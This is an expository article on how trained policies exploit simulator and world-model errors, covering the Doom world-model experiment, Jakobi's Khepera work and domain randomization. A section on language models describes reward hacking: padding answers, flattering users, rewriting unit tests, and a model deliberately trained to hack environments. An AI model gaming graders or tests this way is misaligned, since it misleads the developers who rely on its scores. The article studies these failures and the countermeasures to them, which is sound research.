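# Penalizing Reliance on Badly Modeled Parts of a Training Environment

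## How optimizers come to exploit errors in a training environment

Reinforcement learning produces behavior by trial and error. A *policy*, now usually a neural network, receives an observation, such as a camera image or a typed request, and chooses an action. The surroundings respond, and a number called the *reward* records how well things went. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. This cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. The *training environment* is everything that responds to the policy's actions during training, including whatever produces the reward.

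Robots practice slowly, and falls break hardware, so engineers often train them in a *simulator*, a program that approximates the physical world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys this practice. Current simulators run thousands of robots in parallel, and simulation played a key role in training drone-racing policies that beat human champions. But simulators rely on many approximations. Most treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, while real ones bend and vibrate. Few include the battery, whose voltage drops under load, reducing the available motor torque. Contact between surfaces is especially hard to model, so simulators use point contacts and simplified friction, which can create forces that do not exist in reality. Each of these is a badly modeled feature, meaning a part of the training environment that behaves differently from its counterpart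 in reality or has no counterpart.

The *reality gap* is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance in the real setting. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments that causes it. The mismatch need not be harmful. A walking policy can perform well both in a simulator with the wrong friction and on a real floor if its gait works under both. The mismatch becomes a problem when a policy scores well in simulation because of it.

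### Why search turns up the favorable errors

One might expect simulator errors to help and hurt about equally. Too much friction makes some good policies look bad, too little makes some bad ones look good, and on average it washes out. But training does not take an average. Write a policy's simulated score as

simulated score = real score + error

The training algorithm has access only to the total on the left-hand side. It keeps whatever raises that total, whether skill or a large error in the policy's favor. When an error counts against a policy, the policy scores badly, the algorithm moves away from it, and nobody notices the error.

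Searching more candidate policies tends to select larger simulator errors, even when the simulator is right on average. Suppose every policy is worth exactly 50 points in reality, and the simulator adds independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The best simulated score will be about 65 among ten candidates, 82 among a thousand, and 99 among a million, though the winner is always worth 50.

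Real training is worse than drawing from a pile, because when a small error raises the score, the next round of training can go further in the direction that exploits it. This matters most when the simulator is itself a neural network that learned from recordings (a *world model*), since such a network can be badly wrong about situations that are rare in the recordings. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes this problem in planning, where a planner may query the world model about combinations of state and action that the model has never encountered, which leads to extrapolation errors.

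Researchers use *simulator exploitation* or *model exploitation* to mean raising a score in a simulator through behavior that is worse in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation formally and proves that it is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. It traces the phrase to two papers from 2018 and 2019. The 2018 paper still has the clearest worked example.

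### Learning Doom inside a copy of Doom

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tested whether a policy could learn a video game by practicing only in a neural network's imitation of it. They used Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. Monsters at the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved at an average score above 750 over 100 consecutive runs.

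Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 runs of the real game with a player acting at random. They used the recordings to train one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, which carries a memory from step to step, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies, given the current 64 numbers and the player's action. When fed its own predictions, this second network works as a playable game without any programmed rules. The policy, which they call the controller, was a linear formula with 1,088 adjustable parameters, compared with about 1.7 million in the predicting network. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the controller's parameters to maximize survival time in the learned game. They ran the controller in the real game only after this training.

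In early experiments, the controller exploited errors in its training environment by moving in ways that would not work in the real game. In some runs, its movements kept the monsters from firing a single shot. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that put it out.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why their controller could exploit errors in the learned game. First, the game is only approximate (it cannot correctly track the number of monsters), and it is least accurate in situations unlike its training data, so optimizing a policy for high scores leads it into those situations. The second reason is more specific to their design. The controller received the predicting network's internal memory as input, much as if a player could read a game engine's memory. This made it easier to find movements that pushed the network into a state favorable to the controller.

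Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the learned game more random. The predicting network outputs a probability distribution over next frames, a mixture of several bell curves, and the game continues from a random draw. Separate curves can represent the two outcomes of an all-or-nothing event, such as whether a monster fires or waits. A setting called the *temperature* controls the draw. At a low temperature the most likely outcome comes up almost every time, and raising the temperature makes unlikely outcomes more frequent. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game, averaging over 100 runs.

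| Temperature of the learned game | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | n/a | 210 ± 108 |
| Best entry on the public leaderboard | n/a | 820 ± 58 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller got a nearly perfect score in the learned game but did no better in the real one than a player acting at random. Its 17-step shortfall against random play is small compared with the spread of the results, so I would not conclude that it was worse than random.

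The failure at 0.10 also differs from the one in the early experiments. With so little randomness, the model never sampled the outcome in which a fireball forms, so the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any policy would have scored close to 2,100. The early controller had to find its trick by search, whereas this one could score well without one and had no reason to learn to dodge. In both cases the score depended on harmless monsters, which the real game does not have. The term *reliance* will refer to this kind of dependence.

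At a temperature of 1.00, the monsters are dangerous again. The simulated score drops to 1,145 and the real score more than quadruples, to 868. At 1.15, the real score peaks at 1,092, well above the leaderboard's best entry and above the controller's score in the learned game. The learned game is now harder than the real one, with fireballs that take erratic paths and player deaths that sometimes have no visible cause. At 1.30, the learned game is so hard that the controller learns less, and the real score falls to 753, though with much less variation between runs.

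The simulated scores fall at every step down the table, so choosing a temperature by simulated score alone would mean picking 0.10, which had the worst real score of the five. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the temperature as a setting to tune, but tuning it requires the real scores in the right-hand column, which come from playing the actual game. That is easy in Doom, but tuning on a robot would require the expensive real-world trials that simulation was supposed to avoid.

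### The same failure in newer simulators

Take Cover is a small game and the controller was a linear formula, so better world models may not have the same problem. World models are now used for more ambitious tasks. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learns Minecraft by reinforcement learning inside a video model, and several systems that train robot policies the same way.

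*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies such robot policies and reports a familiar failure in which the video model shows a successful grasp but the real robot, given the same actions, misses. Reinforcement learning on such footage rewards the policy for the model's mistakes. The paper attributes these mistakes to two causes. First, the model bases each prediction on its earlier ones, so small errors grow over a long run. Second, as training changes the policy, the policy's actions drift away from those in the model's training data.

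The mistakes can be very large. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and altered the actions, for instance by overshooting the approach or loosening the grip. They ran each altered sequence to see whether it still worked, then used a released world model to rate it. On one group of tasks, the model rated 79% of the failing sequences above the halfway mark. It rated the successful ones about as highly, so its ratings separated success from failure no better than chance. On another group, it gave low ratings to nearly all the sequences, including successful ones. World models therefore don't inherently overrate failures, but a policy trained in one that does gets little signal that it is failing.

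### Language models and reward hacking

Developers train language models with the same loop. The model is the policy, the prompt is the observation, and the text it produces is the action. For a model that works as an agent, actions also include running commands and editing files. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers use a stand-in to set the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the main kinds. One is a *reward model*: people compare pairs of answers, and a network learns to predict which answer they prefer. Its prediction is the reward. Another AI model can replace the human judges. For mathematics and code, developers often use an answer checker or unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the right output. The *grader* is whatever decides the reward in such a task, whether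 tests, a checker or another model.

*Reward hacking* is gaining reward in a way that does not serve the task the reward was meant to measure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures it in code by counting a solution as a hack if it scores high on the tests used in training and low on a trusted test suite never used in training. Wang and colleagues collect examples ranging from padding answers and flattering the user to rewriting the tests. Their explanation for learned rewards closely resembles Ha and Schmidhuber's for Doom. Strong optimization pushes the policy toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score follows surface features instead of quality. Unit tests have no training data to stray from,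 so their errors come instead from what they leave unchecked.

*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a large model on many production environments that could be hacked. The model learned to hack them, and the researchers write that their industry "lacks a general solution to this problem". However, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less.

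Roboticists have worked on their version of this problem for longer, and their countermeasures fall into three families. The first, *domain randomization*, trains a policy over many randomly varied versions of the environment, so that exploiting the errors in any one version doesn't reliably earn reward. Raising the temperature in Doom is a similar method. The second tests a few behaviors on the real robot, uses the results to predict the *transferability* of others (how closely their simulated behavior will match reality), and penalizes those predicted to transfer poorly. The third applies an *uncertainty penalty*, which deducts reward wherever a learned model's predictions look unreliable. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot video models, using an extra network to estimate how reliable each generated clip is.

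All three methods were developed for physical machines that engineers can, at some cost, test in the real world. Language-model training has slower and less certain equivalents of these tests, such as hidden tests or expert review. It is not yet known whether the same methods work against reward hacking when the flawed part of the environment is a reward model, a simulated tool or user, or a test suite.

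## What it means to rely on a badly modeled feature

A policy *relies* on a feature of its training environment if changing that feature, and nothing else, would change how well the policy does. A walking policy that copes with the wrong friction still relies on friction, because it could not walk without any. The Doom controller likewise relied on monsters that never fire. To tell whether reliance is harmful, consider replacing the simulated feature with the real one. The walking policy still walks, but the Doom controller soon dies.

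In symbols, let J(simulated) be the policy's score with the feature as the simulator has it, and J(real) its score after someone replaces that one feature with an accurate copy. Then

harm from relying on the feature = J(simulated) − J(real)

Engineers can rarely compute this number, because anyone with an accurate copy of the feature would put it in the simulator. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi, a roboticist at the University of Sussex, worked out how to discourage harmful reliance without such a copy.

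### Base set aspects and implementation aspects

Researchers in evolutionary robotics, Jakobi's field, train neural networks by a process modeled on natural selection. An algorithm scores a population of networks on a task, breeds the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. They call the resulting policies *controllers*. A run can need hundreds of thousands of evaluations, which is slow on a physical robot. One early experiment took 65 hours to evolve a controller that only had to steer a small robot without collisions.

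In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) argued that a simulation has to be accurate only in the aspects that a robot's controller uses to do its task. Most researchers at the time thought that a controller would transfer to the real robot if the simulation was based on careful measurements and included the right amount of noise. Jakobi's objection was that this gave no objective way to decide what a simulation should contain.

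The designer first chooses a *base set* of interactions between robot and environment that the behavior is supposed to rely on, such as how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. The parts of the simulation that represent these interactions are its *base set aspects*. The simulation also has to return something in situations the designer did not model, and the arbitrary values that fill those gaps are its *implementation aspects*. A controller can come to depend on them even though they have no basis in reality.

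A single sensor reading can have both base set and implementation aspects. Suppose a real sensor returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The program has to pick specific numbers, perhaps 7 every time or values spread evenly over the range. The range is a base set aspect, but the pattern of values within it is an implementation aspect unless the real sensor happens to produce the same pattern.

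Jakobi then gives two conditions that together are enough for transfer. A controller is *base set exclusive* if its success depends only on base set aspects of the simulation. It is *base set robust* if it can cope with the differences between the simulated base set and the real one. Exclusivity alone would be enough if designers could model the base set perfectly, which they can't. Robustness often comes from feedback. A controller that keeps correcting its course tolerates a wrong wheel speed better than one that follows a fixed sequence of moves.

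Transfer here means that the controller reliably does its job on the real robot. The robot does not have to move the same way it did in simulation, so small inaccuracies in the simulation don't matter as long as the task tolerates some variation in movement.

### How random variation enforces the two conditions

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and build a simulation that models it.
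2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, by enough that a controller cannot score reliably unless it ignores them.
3. Vary every base set aspect from trial to trial as well, by enough to cover the model's likely inaccuracy but not so much that no controller learns the task.

A trial is one attempt at the task, and a controller's score is its average over several trials. Variation between trials works because of this averaging. For example, a trick might earn 100 points in trials where some implementation aspect has a convenient value and 20 points otherwise. If a fraction p of trials have the convenient value, the trick averages 20 + 80p. It loses to an honest controller that earns 80 every time if p is below 75%. If the task is hard and the best honest controller so far earns only 40, the trick wins whenever p is above 25%. The amount of variation a designer needs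 therefore depends partly on how good the honest alternatives are.

This procedure does not require a realistic simulation. Jakobi argues that, with the right variation, a controller that scores reliably in a crude simulation is as likely to transfer as any other. But such controllers are harder to find, and beyond some amount of variation the search finds none.

### Why noise within a trial is not enough

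Step 2 calls for variation from trial to trial because of a failure in an earlier experiment. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors, and fitted the simulation's equations to measurements from the real robot. They then evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving toward a lamp, with three levels of noise on the sensors and motors: none, the level they had measured on the real robot, and double that level. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, 30 in total.

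Afterwards they loaded the controllers onto the real robot and judged by eye, out of 10, how closely its behavior matched the simulation. They also rated how good each behavior was in simulation. The averages were:

| Noise in the simulation | Match, obstacle avoidance | Match, light seeking | Quality, obstacle avoidance | Quality, light seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
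| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Realistic noise gave the best match on both tasks. But the ratings are the researchers' own subjective judgments, and with five runs per condition, one controller can change an average a lot. Without the worst light-seeking controller, the double-noise average on that task would be 6.25 instead of 5.4, still well short of 7.8.

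The individual failures are more informative than the averages. In the noiseless simulation, one obstacle avoider traveled around the room by always turning exactly 90 degrees. Its network could not detect obstacles on one side, which did not matter as long as every turn was exact. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off its circuit and hit obstacles on that side.

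The worst light seeker came from the double-noise condition. In simulation it was close to optimal, if a bit noisy. On the real robot it was useless. It jittered from side to side, crept toward the lamp, and sometimes backed away into the rear wall, earning a match score of 2. Jakobi and colleagues traced the problem to how the network used two light sensors, one on each side of the robot, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors were lit too weakly to drive both wheels at once. In simulation, the exaggerated noise sometimes raised both readings together, which moved the robot forward. The real robot had less noise, so this rarely happened.

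That controller relied on noise. Individual noise values were unpredictable, but their typical size was the same in every trial, so a controller could rely on it like any other constant. Jakobi's 1997 paper addresses this by also varying the noise level between trials. A controller that needs strong noise then fails in the low-noise trials, which lowers its average score.

By this standard, the temperature that Ha and Schmidhuber raised in their learned model of Doom is the weaker kind of randomness, since it was the same in every game a given controller played. Controllers trained at a temperature of 1.15 still did well in the real game, so constant noise does not always lead to reliance, but it does nothing to prevent a controller from relying on the noise itself.

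### A maze made of two corridors

The 1997 paper tests the full method on the Khepera. The robot drives down the stem of a T-shaped maze, passes a light on its left or right, and has to turn toward that side at the junction. The controller therefore needs memory as well as the ability to steer.

Jakobi's simulation of this task has about 300 lines of code and models two separate corridors instead of a T-maze. The robot's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so nearly everywhere in the maze they return the same readings as in a plain, endless corridor. The program starts with one such corridor. After the robot has driven a set distance, the program rotates it by 90 degrees and moves it to the middle of a second corridor, where it faces a wall with open space to the left and right.

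This is wrong in one obvious place. At a real junction, the robot has the opening it came through behind it, whereas the simulation has a solid wall there. Jakobi treated the sensor readings from that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect. In some trials they were at maximum, in some they were low, and in others they were random. Several other quantities needed a value for the simulation to run, but Jakobi did not want controllers to depend on the particular value. Each trial drew them afresh:

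| Implementation aspect | Range of variation |
|---|---|
| Side of the light | Left or right |
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm |
| Robot's starting direction | Up to 22.5 degrees off straight ahead, either way |
| Length of the lit section | 2 to 12 cm |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm |

Real mazes do have widths and lengths, so an implementation aspect need not be pure invention. Here the artificial part is the specific number.

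Each trial also varied the base set slightly for robustness. A random offset to the wheel speeds made the simulated robot curve when it should have gone straight, and the simulation shifted the distances at which the infrared sensors began to respond and reached their maximum.

Good controllers appeared within about 1,000 generations, which took roughly four hours on a workstation and would have taken more than 17 months of continuous driving on a real robot. Jakobi loaded one of them onto the Khepera and ran 60 trials, 20 in each of three corridor widths, with the light on each side half the time. It succeeded in all 60. One corridor was 11 cm wide, narrower than anything in training, so at least for width, the controller could work when the real value lay outside the simulated range.

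Sixty successes in sixty trials are strong evidence that this controller works, although they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. They are weaker evidence that the method works, because Jakobi reports no comparison in the same simulation with the variation switched off. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the success came from the variation rather than from an easy task and a predictable robot.

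A second experiment in the same paper is harder and allows a rough comparison with earlier work. A camera robot hanging from an overhead frame had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square, under lamps that flashed at different frequencies. Controllers that an earlier team had evolved for this task on the real machine were about 80% reliable in restricted lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps. In Jakobi's simulation, camera pixels that landed on a shape returned a brightness of 14 or 15, and pixels on the black walls returned 0 to 13. The simulation changed how it generated values within those ranges from trial to trial, and pixels on the floor or ceiling returned unreliable values across the whole scale.

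The evolved controller succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials under the flashing lamps. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi's own body was blocking the light. The controller came from a crude simulation but outperformed controllers trained in reality, presumably because the real training used only one kind of lighting and those controllers came to rely on it. The comparison is imperfect because the networks also differed. Jakobi had first tried the earlier team's type of network, but repeated runs failed to produce a controller that could handle the variation.

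### Errors that do no harm

The best example of a feature that is badly wrong yet harmless comes from Jakobi's 1998 paper *Running Across the Reality Gap*, which simulates an eight-legged robot. The robot's physics is very hard to simulate when its legs collide, its belly drags on the ground, or some legs push forward while others push back. Jakobi did not try to model these cases accurately, so the simulation matches reality only while the robot is walking properly. Elsewhere it is plainly false. For instance, a simulated leg waving in the air still moves the robot a little, though less the higher the leg is.

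A good walker's legs do not collide, so replacing the false physics of colliding legs with accurate physics would not change its score. Under the definition, the walker therefore does not rely on that physics, and Jakobi reports that the evolved behavior transferred perfectly to the robot. The later paper adjusts the method accordingly, so that designers need to vary only the implementation aspects that are present while the robot performs the behavior properly.

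Still, the false physics affects training, because clumsy early controllers run into it constantly. It does no harm in this simulation because the fastest way to move is to lift the legs that are swinging the wrong way as high as possible, which is also sensible walking. If dragging the belly had been faster than walking, the search would have settled on dragging, and the same inaccuracy would have ruined the result. Whether an error matters depends on whether the highest-scoring behavior relies on it, which a designer can't tell from the size of the error.

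The definition also needs care when a controller can use either of two badly modeled features. For example, a controller might recognize a junction from either of two sensor patterns that exist only in simulation. If one pattern is changed, the controller uses the other, so a test that changes one feature at a time detects no reliance on either. On the real robot, both patterns are missing and the controller fails. Jakobi's method mostly avoids this problem because each trial draws new values for all the listed aspects at once.

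### Errors that all the variants share

Random variation works only against features that differ between trials. If a trick works in every variant, then p is 1 in the arithmetic above, and averaging over more trials changes nothing. Jakobi states that all versions of an implementation aspect must therefore have nothing in common, and concedes that this may be very difficult to ensure in practice. He falls back on the claim that, with enough variation, finding a way to use an unreliable aspect becomes so much harder than ignoring it that evolution will almost always end up ignoring it. This is plausible for a maze and two look-up tables, but it depends on which solutions are easy to find, so it may not hold for a much more powerful optimizer.

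The T-maze simulation also had an error shared by all its trials, which was that it gave the Khepera no momentum. Varying the wheel speeds does not correct this. The omission caused no visible problems because the Khepera is small and light enough for a robust controller to cope with the difference. For the heavier camera robot, Jakobi judged momentum too important to leave out, so he added it to the model and varied its strength.

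General-purpose physics programs share errors that are easier to exploit. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, write that evolution commonly finds simulated robots that "explode" because this throws the main body forward at high speed. The robots' joints separate in a way the program should forbid. The paper also describes missing effects, such as air resistance and lift in a simulator without aerodynamics. An engineer could train in a thousand copies of such a simulator, each with different friction and masses, and every copy would still lack these effects.

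### Errors that nobody has noticed

The method requires the designer to list the aspects to vary and set a range for each. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, who later developed a rival method, object that the designer gets no guidance on what to vary or by how much.

The objection is only partly fair about how much to vary each aspect. Jakobi's rule is to vary base set aspects by about as much as the designer believes the model to be off, which designers usually have some idea of, and to vary implementation aspects until they are useless. There is also an upper limit, which a designer discovers when training stops producing good controllers. But these are rules of thumb, and Jakobi says the guidelines are very general and don't guarantee success.

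The objection is stronger when applied to what to vary, and Jakobi largely agrees with it. Jakobi writes in the 1997 paper that identifying the implementation aspects is the most difficult part of making them unreliable. Most of them are by-products of writing the simulation, and they can be "subtle and hard to spot". Jakobi had put the solid wall behind the robot at the T-junction on purpose, so it was a known inaccuracy that could be randomized. Programmers can't choose to randomize an inaccuracy they haven't noticed. The sensor that always returns 7 could easily go unnoticed, because a programmer who has correctly made it return something between 0 and 13 may see nothing left to fix.

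Jakobi's method offers some protection here because the designer lists the few things the simulation gets right and treats everything else as suspect, rather than trying to list what is wrong. In a program of 300 lines, someone can go through "everything else" line by line. Nobody can do that with a large physics engine, let alone with a world model whose behavior is spread over millions of learned parameters. Jakobi acknowledges that a short list of trusted features also keeps controllers from using real and helpful features of the world that the designer did not think of.

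Varying known features can also disrupt tricks that depend on unnoticed features, if the tricks are delicate. The obstacle avoider that needed turns of exactly 90 degrees would have failed under random changes in wheel speed, even if nobody had thought about the angle of its turns. A sturdier trick, such as a robot exploding, would survive those changes because it does not need precise wheel speeds.

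Later roboticists applied the same basic idea to much larger simulators under the name domain randomization, the main subject of the review *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations*. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux instead developed the transferability approach, which *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) summarizes as giving the optimizer information about the simulation's limits. Its trials on the real robot can expose an error that no one had thought to list, if one of the tested behaviors runs into it.

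## Randomizing the parts a simulator gets wrong

Domain randomization applies Jakobi's trial-to-trial variation to general-purpose physics engines, which have settings such as masses, friction coefficients, motor delays and surface colors. An engineer chooses some of these settings, gives each a range, and has the engine draw new values at the start of every episode (one attempt at the task).

### The objective

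Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters and ξ for one complete list of simulator settings. J(θ, ξ) is the policy's expected return in the world with those settings. Ordinary training keeps ξ fixed and maximizes J(θ, ξ). Domain randomization, as *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations* defines it, maximizes

J(θ) = E[ J(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

where E is the average over draws and p(ξ) is the distribution of settings.

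Suppose a robot hand has to hold a cube. An ordinary grip earns 70 points at any level of friction. Wedging the cube between two fingers earns 95 points if the friction coefficient is above 2, and 10 points otherwise, because the cube falls. The real fingertips have a coefficient of 1, but the engineer has set the simulator to 2.5. A policy trained in that one world learns to wedge, and on the real hand it drops the cube. If the engineer instead draws the coefficient evenly from 0.5 to 3, the wedge works in 40% of the versions:

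- wedge: 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 10 = 44
- ordinary grip: 70

The wedge still works wherever it worked before, but it is no longer the best choice for a policy that has to use the same grip in every version. This depends on the range of coefficients. With coefficients between 1.9 and 3, the wedge would work in 91% of versions and average 87 points, so training would still select it.

Engineers usually redraw the settings once per episode rather than at every time step. *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations* notes that this convention has no rigorous theoretical justification, but there are practical reasons for it. For example, if a program changes the sizes of stacked cubes mid-episode, the cubes overlap or lose contact, causing movement unrelated to the task.

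### From images to physics

Some of the first applications varied only how the simulation looked. Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone to avoid collisions in simulated hallways with varied textures, most of them realistic. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation*, did not aim for realism and chose a task that needs more precision, training a network to locate an object on a table from a single image. They used supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, but the problem of transferring from simulation to the real world is the same.

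The program covered every surface with a random flat color, gradient or checkerboard. It also moved the camera and lights and scattered up to ten other objects on the table. Since the target had a different color in each picture, the network could not rely on color and had to use shape and size. Its average error in locating the target was about 1.5 cm on 480 real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot using two of these networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

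Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the randomization one at a time. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. Leaving other objects out of the training pictures raised the error in cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Removing random image noise made almost no difference.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomized the physics instead. A robot arm had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. They varied 95 parameters, some of them very widely: joint damping ranged from a fifth of its default value to 20 times that value. They did little calibration, and the simulated and real arms moved quite differently when given the same commands. The policies trained only in simulation and then controlled the real arm:

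| Policy | What varied in training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | Everything | 89% | 28 |
| No memory, but sees the last 8 steps | Everything | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | Everything | 67% | 12 |
| No memory | Nothing | 0% | 10 |
| With memory | Everything except the masses of the arm's links | 64% | 22 |
| With memory | Everything except the puck's friction | 48% | 27 |
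| With memory | Everything except the time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| With memory | Everything except sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

The clearest test of randomization compares the two policies that saw only the current state. The one trained with randomization succeeded 67% of the time, and the one trained without it never succeeded. The last four rows show the effect of leaving one kind of parameter fixed. The numbers of trials are small (25% of 12 is three successes), but the drops for timing and sensor noise are too large to be due to chance. Fixing the time between actions reduced success more than fixing the puck's friction did, though few people would list that time among the main physical properties of a puck-pushing task.

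Peng and colleagues drew a new delay at every step and changed the typical delay length every episode. Jakobi's 1997 paper had recommended the same two-level variation to stop controllers from relying on a constant amount of noise.

### Automatic domain randomization

The ranges in these experiments came from people. OpenAI's robotics team had trained a robot hand to turn a block this way, and found that it took a lot of manual tuning, with repeated checks on the robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced the tuning with an algorithm that widens each range as the policy improves. They call it automatic domain randomization. For the policy, it works as follows:

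1. Start with a single version of the world, using values measured on the real robot, so that every range has zero width.
2. Pick one parameter at random and choose the lower or upper end of its range with equal probability. Set the parameter to exactly that value, and draw all the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the current policy in this version and record how many goals it reaches.
4. Once there are enough results for that end of the range, average them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move the end outward by a fixed step. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move the end inward. Then clear the results and repeat.

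The remaining episodes draw every parameter from its range as usual. Testing at the ends of a range matters because a policy could do well on average but fail there.

Akkaya and colleagues first tried this on the block task, in which the hand had to turn a block to up to 50 target orientations in a row. They evaluated all the policies in simulation on the manually tuned ranges and gave each one ten trials on the real hand.

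| Training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, middle | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, late (same training time as hand-tuned) | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, larger run | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first and fourth rows are the fair comparison because those two policies had the same training time and settings apart from the ranges. Their simulated scores are nearly equal, but the fourth-row policy did about five times as well on the real hand. The largest run is harder to interpret because it had much more training as well as ranges that were typically about 30% wider than those in the fourth row.

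An earlier policy trained with the hand-tuned ranges had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. When the team reran the policy after changing the hardware, it averaged 4.0, apparently because the ranges had suited one particular setup.

For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the policy controlled the fingers that carried them out. A full scramble took 43 steps, counting turns of a face and flips of the whole cube. The best policy, trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, averaged 26.8 steps and completed the scramble in two of ten trials. A policy with hand-tuned ranges averaged 1.8 steps. The best result also depended on a cube with sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the system had to estimate those angles from camera images, the average fell to 12.8 steps and no trial completed the scramble.

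Randomization made an even clearer difference to the network that estimated the cube's position from camera images. It raised the error in the cube's orientation from 4 to 6.5 degrees in simulation, but cut it from 129 to 7.8 degrees in reality.

### Why the best simulated score is too high

Training can't average over every possible version of the world. It uses a finite sample, and optimizing on a sample makes the best score look better than it is. Muratore, Gienger and Peters, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the average size of this overestimate the *simulation optimization bias*. With n sampled worlds, training maximizes

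Jn(θ) = (1/n) × [ J(θ, ξ1) + … + J(θ, ξn) ]

For any policy chosen in advance, this estimate is right on average, so E[Jn(θ)] = J(θ). It stops being right once the sample also determines which policy to keep:

1. For every sample and every policy θ, max Jn ≥ Jn(θ), because the best score on the sample is at least as high as any other score on it.
2. Averaging both sides over random samples gives E[max Jn] ≥ J(θ).
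3. This holds for every θ, including the policy with the highest true average. Therefore E[max Jn] ≥ max J.

The bias is the left side of the last line minus the right side. It comes from the same selection effect as with the noisy scores in the first section, except that here the noise comes from which worlds are sampled.

Suppose that half of all worlds are sticky and half are slippery. Grip A scores 100 in sticky worlds and 0 in slippery ones, and grip B does the reverse, so each averages 50 across all worlds. With one sampled world, the better grip always scores 100. With two, the worlds match half the time, and the best score averages 75. The average falls to about 69 with four worlds and 62 with ten. Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected best score never rises as n, the number of sampled worlds, grows. A policy's score on n + 1 worlds is the average of its scores on the n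 + 1 subsets that leave one world out, and no single policy can do better on average than the best policy for each subset.

They use this to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm trains a candidate policy on one sample of worlds, then draws several fresh samples and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate. If the references do much better than the candidate on the worlds they were trained on, the candidate has overfitted to its sample. The algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the average difference and starts again with more worlds if the bound exceeds a chosen threshold. Otherwise it stops, with approximate confidence that the candidate loses no more than the threshold in other worlds from the same distribution.

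Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Policies trained in a single simulated world solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Policies from the new method mostly transferred, and so did those from EPOpt, an older method that also randomizes but lacks this stopping rule. The results support randomization more than the rule, which also takes a lot of computation because every round has to train several extra policies.

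The "true" average in the inequality is an average over the engineer's own distribution of simulated worlds, so more sampling does not remove errors that all those worlds share. Muratore and colleagues say that their estimate assumes the distribution covers the real system, and that nobody can guarantee this.

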